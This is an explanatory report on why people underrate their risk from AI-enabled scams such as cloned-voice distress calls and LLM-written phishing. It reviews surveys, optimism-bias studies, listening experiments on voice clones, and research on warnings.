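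In a survey of 1,500 Canadians by Interac, a payments company, 54 percent worried that criminals would target them in the next six months. Yet one in five said they did not take strong precautions against fraud because they did not think they would fall victim. These answers are compatible, because people can expect to be targeted without expecting to be fooled.

The one-in-five figure is the most direct measure of complacency in these surveys, and it describes a minority. Many in that minority may be right about their own risk, since only about 6% of American adults told Gallup they had lost money to a scammer in 2025. Showing comparative optimism requires asking people to compare their own risk with that of others like them.

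### What people do

Most people take some precautions, but the common ones offer little protection against a distress scam. The table shows what people told AARP in the United States and CommBank in Australia.

| Habit | Share who report it | Effect on a distress call with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Locks devices with a passcode or fingerprint | 85% (AARP) | None |
| Uses a second check when logging in | 80% (AARP) | None |
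| Uses a different password for every account | 35% (AARP) | None |
| Answers calls from unknown numbers | 21% (AARP) | Lets the caller through |
| Has discussed AI scams with relatives or friends | 33% (CommBank) | May help the person recognise the scam |
| Has set up a code word with loved ones | 20% (CommBank) | Exposes the caller if the person asks for it |

A unique password stops a criminal who has stolen one login from using it elsewhere, but it does not protect a father who believes he is talking to his daughter. The 35% rate of unique password use is therefore limited evidence of carelessness about scams, although it is often cited as such. Refusing calls from unknown numbers does help, except when the caller fakes a familiar number, as Brightwell's caller apparently did.

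Wording also affects reports of behaviour. Interac says that at least four in five Canadians sign up for two-factor authentication, the second check in the table, but that only about a third always or usually enable it. Someone who uses it only for a bank account could be counted in the first figure but not the second, so quoting either figure alone would be misleading.

Seventy-four percent of the Australians surveyed agreed that they should set up a code word, but only 20% had done so. Interac found that most Canadians had no family password, and 13% had never heard of the idea. Relatively few people in the Malwarebytes survey had created a family code word, according to Help Net Security.

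The Australian result is the clearest sign of a gap between concern and behaviour, because the same people answered both questions. At least 54% thought they should have a code word but did not have one. But agreeing with good advice in a survey takes little effort, so some of the 74% who agreed may never have thought about it before. And by the rough estimate in the previous section, a code word may barely be worth the time it takes, so a family without one may be making a small mistake or none.

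Surveys provide little data on the most useful habit, hanging up and calling back on a known number. The closest measure in these data is from the Australian survey, where 55% of small businesses had cross-checked a supplier's payment details in the previous six months, a step that would expose a fake invoice.

heise online's *AI fraud* reports a similar pattern with images and videos among German internet users. In a survey for Germany's cybersecurity office and police, almost half say they can identify AI-generated content, but very few look closely.

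Many people also don't know what to do after being scammed. Sixty-five percent of American adults told Gallup that they would not know where to report a loss of $5,000.

When people explain why they don't do more about scams, they cite lack of time and feeling overwhelmed more often than lack of concern. In Interac's survey of Canadians, 57% said lack of time held them back, and 53% felt they should be doing more but found it overwhelming. Only one in five said they did not expect to be victims. People may rather blame a busy life than admit they aren't worried, but the gap between these figures is large. A campaign that frightened the 53% further might only make them feel more overwhelmed.

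Others may have given up because they think nothing they do will help (low response efficacy), which can look like complacency. Censuswide, a polling company, reports that 69% of 2,000 British adults in February 2026 thought online fraud was unavoidable, and describes the public as "not moved to act". But the poll result doesn't establish that these people had given up, since someone could think that fraud will always exist and still call their son back before sending money.

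All of these surveys come from rich countries, mostly English-speaking ones, so they are a poor guide to how people elsewhere see the risk.

### When a fake agency called

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) staged a scam for *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, which let them test what people did rather than rely on what people said in surveys. In late 2021 they contacted 644 older people around Chicago in the name of an invented government body, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. The people they contacted had an average age of almost 86 and all belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but the researchers did not warn them about the test.

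The researchers sent every participant two letters about unusual activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits (the American state pension and health insurance for older people). They also emailed the 223 participants whose email addresses they had. A human caller then tried to phone each participant twice. The researchers wanted people to confirm account details and give personal information, not to send money.

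The researchers used the phone records to sort participants into three groups:

- **No engagement:** 441 people (68.5%) neither answered the phone nor called the number in the letter.
- **Sceptical:** 97 people (15.1%) spoke to the caller but raised doubts, for example by asking what the task force was, and gave no personal information.
- **Not sceptical:** 106 people (16.4%) went along with the conversation, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. About 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

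Most participants (68.5%) escaped the scam because they never spoke to the fake agency, but that does not mean they saw through it. Some may have been out, and others may never answer calls from strangers. Some may also have tried to respond online, since the researchers recorded 246 visits to the agency's website but could link only 20 participants to them. Among the 203 people who did speak to the agency, 52% showed no scepticism.

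Yu and colleagues think the 16.4% figure is probably too low, because real scammers use the names of real agencies. But it isn't an estimate for the general public, because the participants were much older than most adults, many lived in retirement communities, and 13% had dementia. The experiment also didn't involve AI or a relative's voice, so it can't show how the same people would have responded to a clone of a grandson's voice.

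The researchers had already measured participants' awareness of scams on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score means less awareness. People who went along with the caller averaged 2.55, compared with 2.25 for the sceptics and 2.17 for those who never engaged. The group that went along was still the least aware after the researchers excluded people with dementia. But the differences were small, and even that group was, on average, well towards the aware end of the scale.

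## Why do people expect scams to happen to someone else?

People tend to judge their own risk by their sense of control and the fact that they haven't been scammed before, but they judge other people's risk by picturing a typical victim. Both habits make scams look like something that happens to others. Psychologists disagree about how large this bias is, partly because most people who expect to avoid losing money to a scam in a given year are right.

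### Weinstein's test

A person who claims to be less at risk than average may be right, but if the members of a group rate themselves, on average, as less at risk than their peers, some of them must be wrong. The psychologist Neil Weinstein based a test on this fact in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely.

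Weinstein (1987), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, repeated the test with 296 adults in New Jersey. They rated their risk from 32 hazards against that of other people of their age and sex, on a seven-point scale from "much below average" (−3) to "much above average" (+3). An unbiased group should average about zero. This group averaged significantly below zero on 25 of the hazards, including −0.54 for being mugged. Age, sex and education made little difference.

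The bias was strongest for hazards that people thought would already have affected them if they were ever going to. It was also stronger for hazards that seemed preventable and weaker for those people had more experience with. The bias was no greater for more serious hazards, which counts against the popular idea that people deny a risk because it frightens them.

Scams fit this pattern well. They seem preventable because the victim has to hand over the money. A woman who has hung up on scammers for 40 years also has good reason to trust her record, but those callers could not sound like her grandson. Weinstein found that older people relied more on this kind of reasoning from past experience.

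### Identity theft and phishing

Researchers can also ask people to rate themselves and others separately, then compare the ratings. Betts, Baguley and colleagues (2025) did this in two British studies, reported in *Comparative optimism for judgements about online identity theft*. Participants rated how likely someone was to steal their own and other people's personal information online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

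The first study, which ran from 2014 to 2016, covered 101 people aged 16 to 18, 226 university students aged 18 to 24 and 147 adults aged 25 and over. All three groups rated themselves safest, with average scores between 3.15 and 3.47, compared with 4.31 to 4.60 for strangers.

The second study, of 313 university students between 2021 and 2023, found almost no gap. The students rated their own risk at 4.58 and that of eight comparison groups at 4.66 on average. They rated their friends, families and enemies as slightly safer than themselves. Betts and colleagues still describe the result as comparative optimism, but the small gap comes mainly from higher risk ratings for people younger or older than the students.

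University students in the two studies rated strangers nearly the same, 4.60 and 4.68, while they rated themselves 3.47 in the first study and 4.58 in the second. Students may have come to see themselves as more exposed, but the difference could also be because the studies used different people and different lists of comparison groups.

The second study also measured students' past experience of identity theft. Students with more experience were more afraid of it, and the more fearful students rated their own risk higher. Experience had no statistically significant effect on the gap between students' ratings of their own risk and other people's. The estimate pointed towards a narrower gap, so the study doesn't rule out a modest effect.

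Identity theft is an imperfect stand-in for a scam, because a thief can steal card details from a shop's database without fooling the customer. Phishing, in which a scammer sends a message to get someone to click a link or give away information, is a closer match. *We think we're better than others at avoiding online scams* (Reynolds, 2020) describes experiments by Blair Cox and colleagues at New York University on how people predict their responses to phishing.

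Cox's team showed 146 participants 12 emails based on real phishing attempts. Some participants predicted whether they would do what the email asked, and others predicted whether a similar student would. All of them saw base rates, the percentages of people who had actually done such things. For example, 37.3% of students at a university had clicked a link to sign a pledge about illegal film downloads. Participants seemed to use these figures when predicting other people's behaviour but not their own.

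In Scientific American's *Misdiagnosing Our Cyberhealth*, a member of the research team reports results from a study of 432 adults. On average, participants put their own chance of responding to a phishing attempt at 13% and another person's at about 19%. For every 10% rise in the base rate, participants' predictions about others rose by 8% and their predictions about themselves by 3.5%.

The researchers then tracked the eye movements of 160 people. Participants glanced at the base rates 12% less often when judging themselves than when judging others, and did not seem to realize it. The Scientific American article largely attributes the weak effect of base rates on self-predictions to people not looking at the figures. But a 12% difference in glances seems too small to explain why the figures moved self-predictions less than half as much as predictions about others. Many participants probably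 saw the number and decided that it didn't apply to them.

People can be right to think they are less at risk than others, since they know things about themselves that a group average leaves out. The gap between 13% and 19% shows that at least one of the predictions was wrong, but not which one. *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* notes that people often judge their own risk accurately and overestimate their peers'. Cox's participants only predicted what they would do, so the experiments can't show whether 13% was too low.

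A bigger problem is that the participants knew the emails were phishing attempts. When the researchers presented the emails as legitimate, the gap between self and others disappeared. People were therefore confident about resisting a scam that someone had already pointed out to them, but real scammers try to hide what they are doing. When a scammer targeted Sharon Brightwell, she thought she was deciding whether to get her daughter out of jail.

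### The imagined victim

In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 84% of Americans said adults aged 65 and over were extremely or very likely to fall victim to an online scam or attack. Only 22% said the same of adults aged 30 and under. Yet 73% of adults under 30 reported that at least one of six kinds of online scam or attack had happened to them at some time, compared with 66% of those aged 65 and over. Because the question covered people's whole lives, older people should, if anything, have reported more, as they have had more years in which to encounter a scammer.

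The stereotype of the older scam victim has some basis. Older victims report larger losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints, and a stolen retirement fund is harder to rebuild at 75 than at 30. But the public seems to have confused how much older victims lose with how often older people are scammed.

Older people share this view of their own age group. Eighty-two percent of those aged 65 and over said people their age were highly likely to fall victim, but 64% also said they knew at least a fair amount about avoiding online scams. At least 46% therefore held both beliefs, perhaps because they see themselves as exceptions.

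*Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (Weinstein, 1982) suggests that people who don't resemble their image of a typical victim may conclude that they are safe, even when the differences have nothing to do with the risk. A 35-year-old accountant who pictures scam victims as lonely widows will feel safe, though neither her age nor her job would stop her from answering a call that imitates her brother's voice.

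In 2016, the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, asked 2,021 adults to pick the more likely scam victim from pairs of descriptions. Fletcher and Pessanha, in *Cracking the Invulnerability Illusion*, report that 80% chose someone over 65 rather than someone under 35, and 82% chose someone of low intelligence rather than high. But respondents who had lost money to a scam in the previous year were younger and better educated than the full sample.

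Fletcher and Pessanha's best-known result, that 83% chose "others" over "me", is weaker evidence of bias than they take it to be. The question offered no way to answer "equally likely", and "others" could mean everyone else in the country. A person at average risk would be right to expect the next victim to be somebody else.

People sometimes imagine a younger victim, too. In both of Betts's studies, participants gave their highest ratings for identity theft to people younger than themselves. The researchers suggest that people believe wisdom comes with age. Perhaps people find it easy to see both older and younger groups as more foolish than themselves.

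### Why a cloned voice is frightening

Comparative optimism concerns who people expect to suffer a harm. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied a separate question, why some hazards alarm people more than others that do as much damage. From the 1970s onwards, he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and how well people understand the danger. Two broad dimensions, which Slovic called dread and unknown risk, accounted for most of the differences in how people rated the hazards.

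People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic, such as a nuclear accident. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. People rate dreaded hazards as riskier and want them regulated more strictly, whereas experts' ratings follow expected deaths more closely. Driving is familiar and voluntary, and it rarely makes the news, so it causes less alarm than its death toll would suggest.

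The table applies Slovic's main qualities to two AI-enabled scams. The entries are judgements, not survey results.

| Quality that raises alarm | Investment scam with a faked endorsement | Distress call with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | No, the victim chooses to invest | Yes, the call comes uninvited |
| Uncontrollable | Seems controllable | Seems controllable to people who trust their ear |
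| Dreadful to imagine | Not until the money has gone | Yes, a child seems to be in danger |
| Catastrophic | No, it strikes one household at a time | No, it strikes one household at a time |
| New | An old fraud with new advertising | Yes |
| Hard to observe | Yes, a fake account can show false profits | Yes, the listener may hear nothing odd |

On this account, a cloned relative's voice should cause more alarm than an investment scam, even though the FBI links far more money to AI-related investment fraud. That prediction fits the high concern people reported in Starling Bank's survey after the pollster explained voice cloning, and the attention that distress calls get.

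Slovic's work therefore explains complacency about investment scams well but complacency about cloned voices poorly. It also can't explain why someone who finds voice cloning frightening still expects to escape it. A sense of control explains this better, since Joan, the invented mother described earlier, can dread the technology and still trust herself to recognize a fake voice.

### Could the bias come from the questionnaire?

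Harris and Hahn (2011) argue in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* that unbiased people can produce results that look like optimism when they rate a rare event on a short scale. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* with lung cancer, which they say affects about 6% of people in Britain. Gallup's figure for American adults scammed in 2025 was also about 6%, so the same arithmetic applies to scams.

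Suppose that everyone knows for certain whether a scammer will take their money this year. The 6% who will lose money circle +3, the highest answer available. The other 94% know that their risk is zero, which is only a little below the 6% average, so they circle −1. The group's average is:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A psychologist would read −0.76 as strong comparative optimism, even though nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to average zero, the future victims would have to circle a number almost 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at +3. Small samples make the problem worse because they are more likely to contain too few future victims than too many. If only 5 people in a sample of 100 were future victims, the average would fall to −0.80.

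The effect can occur when people have some accurate knowledge of their own risk, even though they can't see the future. For example, someone who never invests online is right to call their risk of investment fraud below average.

Harris and colleagues tested this explanation by asking 102 female students about rare good events as well as bad ones. Wishful thinkers should expect more than their share of good luck, but the students thought they were less likely than average to win an award for their work or marry a millionaire. An event's perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and its perceived desirability explained none. The students also didn't think they were less likely than average to experience mugging or burglary, the crimes on the list most like scams.

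Kruger, in *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, proposes a psychological cause that predicts much the same pattern. When people compare themselves with the average person, they think mostly about their own chances. They see that a rare misfortune is unlikely to happen to them and forget that it is just as unlikely to happen to anyone else. This is a real error, but it doesn't come from a feeling that they are special.

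In *Taking stock of unrealistic optimism*, Weinstein and others who defend the existence of the bias reply that these criticisms apply mainly to comparing group averages, one of four ways of measuring it. They also think the problems are less serious than they seem, even for that method. But most of the evidence on scams consists of group averages.

The phishing experiments provide the strongest evidence. Participants put their own chance at 13% and another person's at 19%. A short scale can't explain this difference, because they answered in percentages and could have given much higher numbers. The people predicting their own behaviour were also much like the people they were compared with. The difference is real but moderate, and participants were far from believing themselves invulnerable.

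### From one year to ten

A person at average risk who says "not me this year" has a 94% chance of being right. The same person would be much less safe in saying "not me this decade". If everyone faced a 6% risk each year, and one year's luck had no bearing on the next, the chance of losing money at least once in ten years would be:

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46, or 46%

This overstates the risk for most people, because some victims lose money repeatedly. In the extreme case, scammers would defraud the same 6% of people every year, and the ten-year figure would also be 6%. In a less extreme case, a tenth of adults would face a 33% risk each year and the rest would face 3%. The yearly average would still be 6%, but only about 33% of adults would lose money during the decade, and 26% of the lower-risk group would.

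The Pew survey shows signs of this clustering. It covered six kinds of scam or attack, which 48%, 36%, 29%, 24%, 10% and 7% of adults had experienced. If each kind struck people independently of the others, about 85% of adults would have experienced at least one. In fact, 73% had, and 22% had experienced three or more. The same people therefore tend to have several of these experiences, although some may have counted a single incident twice, for example when a scam message led to fraudulent card charges.

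Only 21% of adults in that survey said they had ever lost money to an online scam or attack, less than half the simple ten-year figure of 46%. The two aren't fully comparable, because Gallup's 6% includes offline scams and people forget small losses. Still, 46% looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. It also covers scams of every kind, many of which take small sums, so it is a poor guide to the much smaller chance of losing thousands to a cloned voice.

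### Does feeling safe make people easier to scam?

In his 1982 study, Weinstein asked 100 students about 45 health problems and found that comparative optimism reduced their interest in taking precautions by making them worry less. He didn't measure whether they took precautions, and the study covered health problems rather than scams, in which someone is trying to deceive the person at risk.

Evidence about scam victims is mixed. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 3,087 adults about their view of the world in *Exposed to Scams* (2025), a study for the FINRA Foundation, an American investor education charity. Nineteen percent said they had lost money to a scam in the previous 12 months, about three times Gallup's figure, but the sample was not random.

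The researchers expected people who believe the world is just to be easier to scam, because they might trust others more, but found no such link. Respondents with a more negative view of the world reported more scams. Of those who most strongly believed the world is unfair, 25% had lost money to a scam, compared with 17% of those who believed it least. The rate was also 25% among people who most strongly believed that one person's gain is another's loss, and 14% among those who believed it least. After adjusting for age, income, gender and race, these last two rates were 21% and 14%.

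Losing money to a criminal could easily persuade someone that the world is unfair, so the beliefs may be a result of the scam rather than a cause. The survey counts against the idea that a generally positive outlook makes people easy targets, but it doesn't test comparative optimism because it didn't ask people how likely they thought they were to become victims.

Confidence in one's own abilities may be riskier than general optimism. In a survey of 820 Malaysian adults, *Personal, environmental and behavioral predictors associated with online fraud victimization among adults* found that overconfident people were more likely to have been victims of online fraud. The survey can't show that the overconfidence came before the fraud. To test that, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think they are to be scammed, before any scam happens, and then follow them for several years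 to see who loses money.

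## Can people recognise a cloned voice or a faked message?

People can't reliably recognise a cloned voice or a faked message. In listening tests, they do slightly to moderately better than chance at telling clones of strangers' voices from real recordings, and they are almost as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. AI-written emails that draw on personal details also get more clicks than generic phishing. A mother might do better with her son's voice than these listeners did with strangers' voices, but she would be safer if she didn't have to rely on recognising it.

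### Sensitivity and response bias

The percentage of answers a person gets right doesn't show how they reached that score. In a test where half the recordings are clones, someone who always answers "real" and someone who always answers "fake" both score 50%, though the first catches no clones and the second catches them all.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure two things separately instead of relying on a single score. Sensitivity is how well a person tells fakes from genuine items, and response bias is how much they lean towards one answer whatever the item.

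Both come from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of clones that a listener calls fake. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of real voices that the listener calls fake. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and bias (c) are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of one half gives 0, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. A d′ of 0 means that the listener can't tell clones from real voices at all. The value of c is positive when the listener leans towards answering "real" and negative when they lean towards "fake". Some researchers count the real voice as the thing to detect, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

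Suppose Ana calls 60% of clones fake, but also 20% of real voices. Her d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, and her c is about 0.3. Tom calls 80% of clones fake, and 40% of real voices. His d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09, the same as Ana's, but his c is about −0.3. Tom catches more clones only because he is more willing to call any voice fake. In a test with equal numbers of clones and real voices, both would score 70%.

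### Clones of strangers' voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with commercial voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. They then recruited 604 listeners for two tests.

In one test, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't mention AI. When one recording was a real person and the other was a clone of that person's voice, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners were not just saying "same person" to everything.

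In the other test, 300 people heard one recording at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, where 0 is chance, with very little bias toward either answer. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones. Barrington and colleagues did not measure how confident listeners were.

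Listeners did even worse in another study. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 people in Britain to judge whether 40 human voices and 40 clones were human. They called 62% of the human voices human, and 58% of the clones. Their average d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another 50 people did much better, with a d′ of 1.30, when the AI voices were generic and did not copy anyone.

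In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on the same human voices and clones. The participants were right 54% of the time, with a d′ of 0.20.

Differences in the recordings probably explain much of the gap between these results and Barrington's. Lavan's team used read sentences about rainbows and removed breaths, clicks and background noise. Barrington's team included spontaneous speech, and their listeners did better with it and with longer clips. Barrington's team suggests asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

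People would struggle to recognise a cloned voice in a distress scam like the one against Sharon Brightwell, where the scammer needs the clone for only a few seconds and can use sobbing to hide its flaws.

Accent may also affect whether people take a voice for human. In *Eh?* (2025), Kirk played human and AI-enhanced voices to two groups of 100 people, in a standard Scottish accent and in the Dundee dialect. The first group, mostly Scottish, told the voices apart better than chance, and about equally well in both accents. But they leaned towards answering "human", mainly for the Dundee voices, perhaps because they didn't expect software to speak that way. The second group, from southern and eastern England, was worse overall at telling the voices apart and leaned towards "human" more evenly across the two accents. A family with a strong regional accent might therefore wrongly treat that accent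 as proof that a voice is human.

None of these experiments tested people on a relative's voice. A mother who has heard her daughter speak for decades may notice a wrong word or rhythm that a stranger would miss, so the experiments could underestimate her ability to detect a fake. They could also overestimate how likely she is to suspect one, because the participants had just been told to expect fakes, while she has had no such warning and may be frightened.

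### Voices in scam calls

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones reading scam scripts. They wrote the openings of four calls, including a warning from a bank and news of a lottery win. Two American men read two scripts each, and two AI voices did the same, so every script had a human and an AI version. Each speaker read each of their scripts once calmly and once urgently. Twenty-two Americans heard all 16 recordings, which lasted 10 to 15 seconds each, and answered "AI-generated", "human" or "uncertain".

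Participants were right 37.5% of the time, while random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Bhatti and colleagues call the result worse than chance because they compare it with 50% and count every "uncertain" as a mistake. The d′ of about zero is a better summary because it means participants showed almost no ability to tell the voices apart.

The result is still tentative because it depends on 22 participants and four voices. The AI voices were generic commercial ones, the kind that Lavan's listeners could often identify. The participants might have done better if the human actors had read less stiffly.

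Listeners said they took "um", pauses, breathing and emotion as signs that a speaker was human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the men and the software. One participant judged a synthetic voice "too genuine" to be AI, and others called human recordings robotic or too flawless. Distress calls are full of the emotion that these listeners associated with a human voice.

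Barrington's listeners also often mentioned background noise, but the researchers found no sign that it affected their performance. The FBI's advice to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice therefore relies on something most people do badly, and on clues that software can imitate.

### Emails written by AI

People used to be able to look for signs of a scam email such as bad grammar and a greeting to "Dear customer". Language models remove the bad grammar and can easily replace the generic greeting with personal details.

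*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large trial. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university. For some recipients, a program searched the web for information about them, wrote a profile and then wrote a personal email, at a cost of about three cents each. The link was clicked by 10% of these recipients, compared with about 4% of those who got a generic email.

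That comparison overstates the effect of personalisation. Only people with public information about them online could receive a personalised email, and these people were also more likely to click on generic ones. Roughly 7% of them clicked when sent a generic email written by AI. Compared with that rate, personalisation raised the click rate by about half rather than almost tripling it.

The table compares the share of recipients who clicked in this trial and in two earlier, much smaller ones. The earlier trials are from *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) and *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026).

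| Trial | People | Generic phishing | Written by AI | Written by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | about 4% | 10% | 24% |

People in the two small trials had agreed to take part in a study, which may help explain the high click rates. In the largest trial, human experts still did better than AI, but they wrote only 100 emails, and the work took nearly 12 hours.

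*AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the true effect of AI is probably larger. The team used simple models that ran on its own computers, and the recipients had received security training and an advance warning. But the university let the emails past its spam filter, which a criminal would have to get through.

Clicking also doesn't necessarily lead to losing money, and people who didn't click had not necessarily recognised the email as fake, since some may never have opened it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It reports that participants who rated 35 AI-written phishing emails found the more personal ones less suspicious. A scammer who researches a target and mentions a real colleague or project can therefore make the reader less wary.

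### Confidence and accuracy

In the Pew survey, 71% of Americans said they knew at least a fair amount about avoiding scams. In an AARP survey, 64% said they were confident they could spot AI-driven scams. Neither survey tested whether they were right.

CommBank surveyed Australians and tested whether they could tell real images from AI-generated ones. While 89% were at least somewhat confident that they could spot an AI-generated scam, respondents sorted the images correctly only 42% of the time. The bank presents this as a gap between confidence and reality.

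The two numbers measure different things, because the question was about scams and the test was about images. Someone who can't tell a synthetic face from a photograph may still recognise a scam when asked for cryptocurrency. People who said they were "somewhat" confident also didn't claim to be right every time.

Even as a measure of how well people judge images, the 42% depends heavily on which images the bank chose. Its press release illustrates the test with faces from a 2022 study in which people could not tell synthetic faces from real ones. The young adults in Ivory's experiment saw a different set of faces and judged 65% of them correctly.

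Ivory and colleagues also found that people who were good at judging faces were hardly any better than others at judging voices. Performance on one explained only 2% of the variation in performance on the other, and the link was not statistically significant. CommBank's test, in which many people misjudged a particular set of images, therefore can't show how many would misjudge a cloned voice or pay a scammer.

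A fair way to test overconfidence is to ask people how sure they are of each answer, as Ivory and colleagues did on a scale from 1 to 5. For voices, average confidence was 3.83 when participants were right and 3.74 when they were wrong. Participants were also slightly more confident about voices than about faces, although they were much worse at judging voices.

In the scam-script experiment, 47% of participants were "very confident" about at least five of the 16 recordings. Participants also gave confident answers about several recordings that most of them got wrong. Feeling certain that a caller is your son is therefore poor evidence that it is him.

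### Why listening harder is a weak defence

Listening more carefully does not seem to help much. Nautilus reported that in an earlier study by Mai, participants were no better at detecting fake speech when they replayed the clips, and hearing examples of fakes first improved their detection by less than 4%. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training did not improve people's judgements.

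Even people who are good at recognising cloned voices would have trouble if clones were rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 urgent calls in a relative's voice is a clone (an invented rate, since nobody knows the real one). Out of 100,000 such calls, 100 would be clones and 99,900 would be real.

If everyone listened like Ana, they would doubt 60 of the 100 clones and accept the other 40. They would also doubt 19,980 real calls, so clones would make up only about 0.3% of the 20,040 calls they doubted.

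If everyone became as suspicious as Tom, only 20 clones would get through, but people would also doubt 39,960 real relatives. Being much better at telling the two apart would help more, but even if a listener doubted 90% of clones and only 5% of real voices, about 98% of the calls they doubted would be real.

An urgent call that also demands cash for bail is far more likely to be a scam than an ordinary urgent call. If half of such calls used a clone, Ana would be right 75% of the time when she doubted a voice, but a third of the calls she believed would still be clones. Her belief in the voice is therefore a poor reason to hand over $15,000. The demand for money is a better warning sign, and she can notice it without judging the voice.

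*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) explains that it is a mistake to treat a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking, because a voice can sound convincingly like a particular person without coming from them. In a 2019 case it describes, criminals reportedly imitated a German energy executive's voice well enough that the head of a British subsidiary recognised it as his boss's and transferred about $240,000.

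Calling back on a known number answers that question. It works equally well for Ana and Tom, and against a human impersonator as well as a clone. A false alarm does little harm, because a real son loses only a minute taking his mother's call. If he doesn't answer, she needs to try someone else before paying. The rule should apply to every urgent request for money, even when the voice sounds exactly right.

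### Spotting a scam and checking it

People can suspect a scam and still go through with it. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey and experiment with 3,157 Australians. Of the scam victims among them, 30% said they had suspected a scam but went ahead anyway, and 87% had made no independent check before they realised they had been scammed.

The 87% doesn't show how rarely people in general check. People who check in time usually avoid becoming victims, so a survey of victims will mostly find people who didn't check in time. The 30% may also be too high, because people who have lost money can easily misremember having had doubts.

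The same participants judged whether mock investment advertisements were scams, and were right 62% of the time on average. CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over did best, with 64% correct, compared with 60% for those aged 18 to 24. In the bank's earlier image test, the over-65s were 6% less accurate than younger people. Older people may know more about investments than about synthetic faces, but both differences are small.

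Only 4.7% of victims aged 65 and over had spoken to someone before realising it was a scam, compared with 7% of all victims. This comparison has the same weakness as the 87%, because it leaves out older people who avoided a scam by talking to someone. But the victims' explanations suggest that many saw no need for help. Among those aged 65 and over who hadn't sought help, 51% said they thought they could handle it themselves. Among victims in this age group who had made no checks, 53% said they hadn't thought it necessary. Both shares were the highest of any age group.

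## Do warnings change what people do, and which wording works?

Warnings given in advance change what people think more reliably than what they do. In two Scottish experiments, listeners who read that AI can reproduce Scottish accents became less inclined to assume that a voice was human, while a plain warning about AI deception made no measurable difference. Those experiments measured only how people judged recordings. Studies that tested whether warnings stop people from giving away information or obeying a caller found either no protection or protection that was gone two weeks later. The most promising wording tells people what AI can now imitate and then gives them one simple thing to do, although the evidence for adding that instruction comes mostly from health research.

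### When fear leads to a precaution

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work, because frightened people don't always protect themselves.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory, in which people decide whether to take a precaution by judging how severe a threat is, how susceptible they are to it and how well they can cope with it. Their ability to cope depends on whether the precaution would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) and how much trouble it would be. Under this theory, people are most likely to act when the threat seems real and the precaution seems effective and manageable.

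Rogers's theory is mainly about what people think. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that the communication researcher Kim Witte added fear back with the extended parallel process model. In Witte's model, people who hear about a danger ignore the message unless they decide that the danger is serious and could affect them. If they do, they become afraid, and what they do next depends on whether they think they can protect themselves. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes two possible outcomes: danger control, in which people take the precaution, and fear control, in which they try to feel better without becoming any safer, for example by denying the threat or resenting the message.

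The table applies Witte's model to Joan, the invented mother who is sure she would know her son's voice.

| | Joan thinks a precaution would work | Joan thinks nothing would work |
|---|---|---|
| **She thinks a cloned call could fool her** | She agrees on a code word with her son | She avoids the subject or decides the stories are exaggerated |
| **She thinks it couldn't** | She sees no reason to bother | She sees no reason to bother |

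A frightening message could move Joan from the bottom row to the top, but it would help her only if she ended up in the top left. Many people may already be in the top right, perhaps including the Canadians who told Interac that they found doing more about fraud overwhelming. A precaution they believe in would help them more than a stronger warning.

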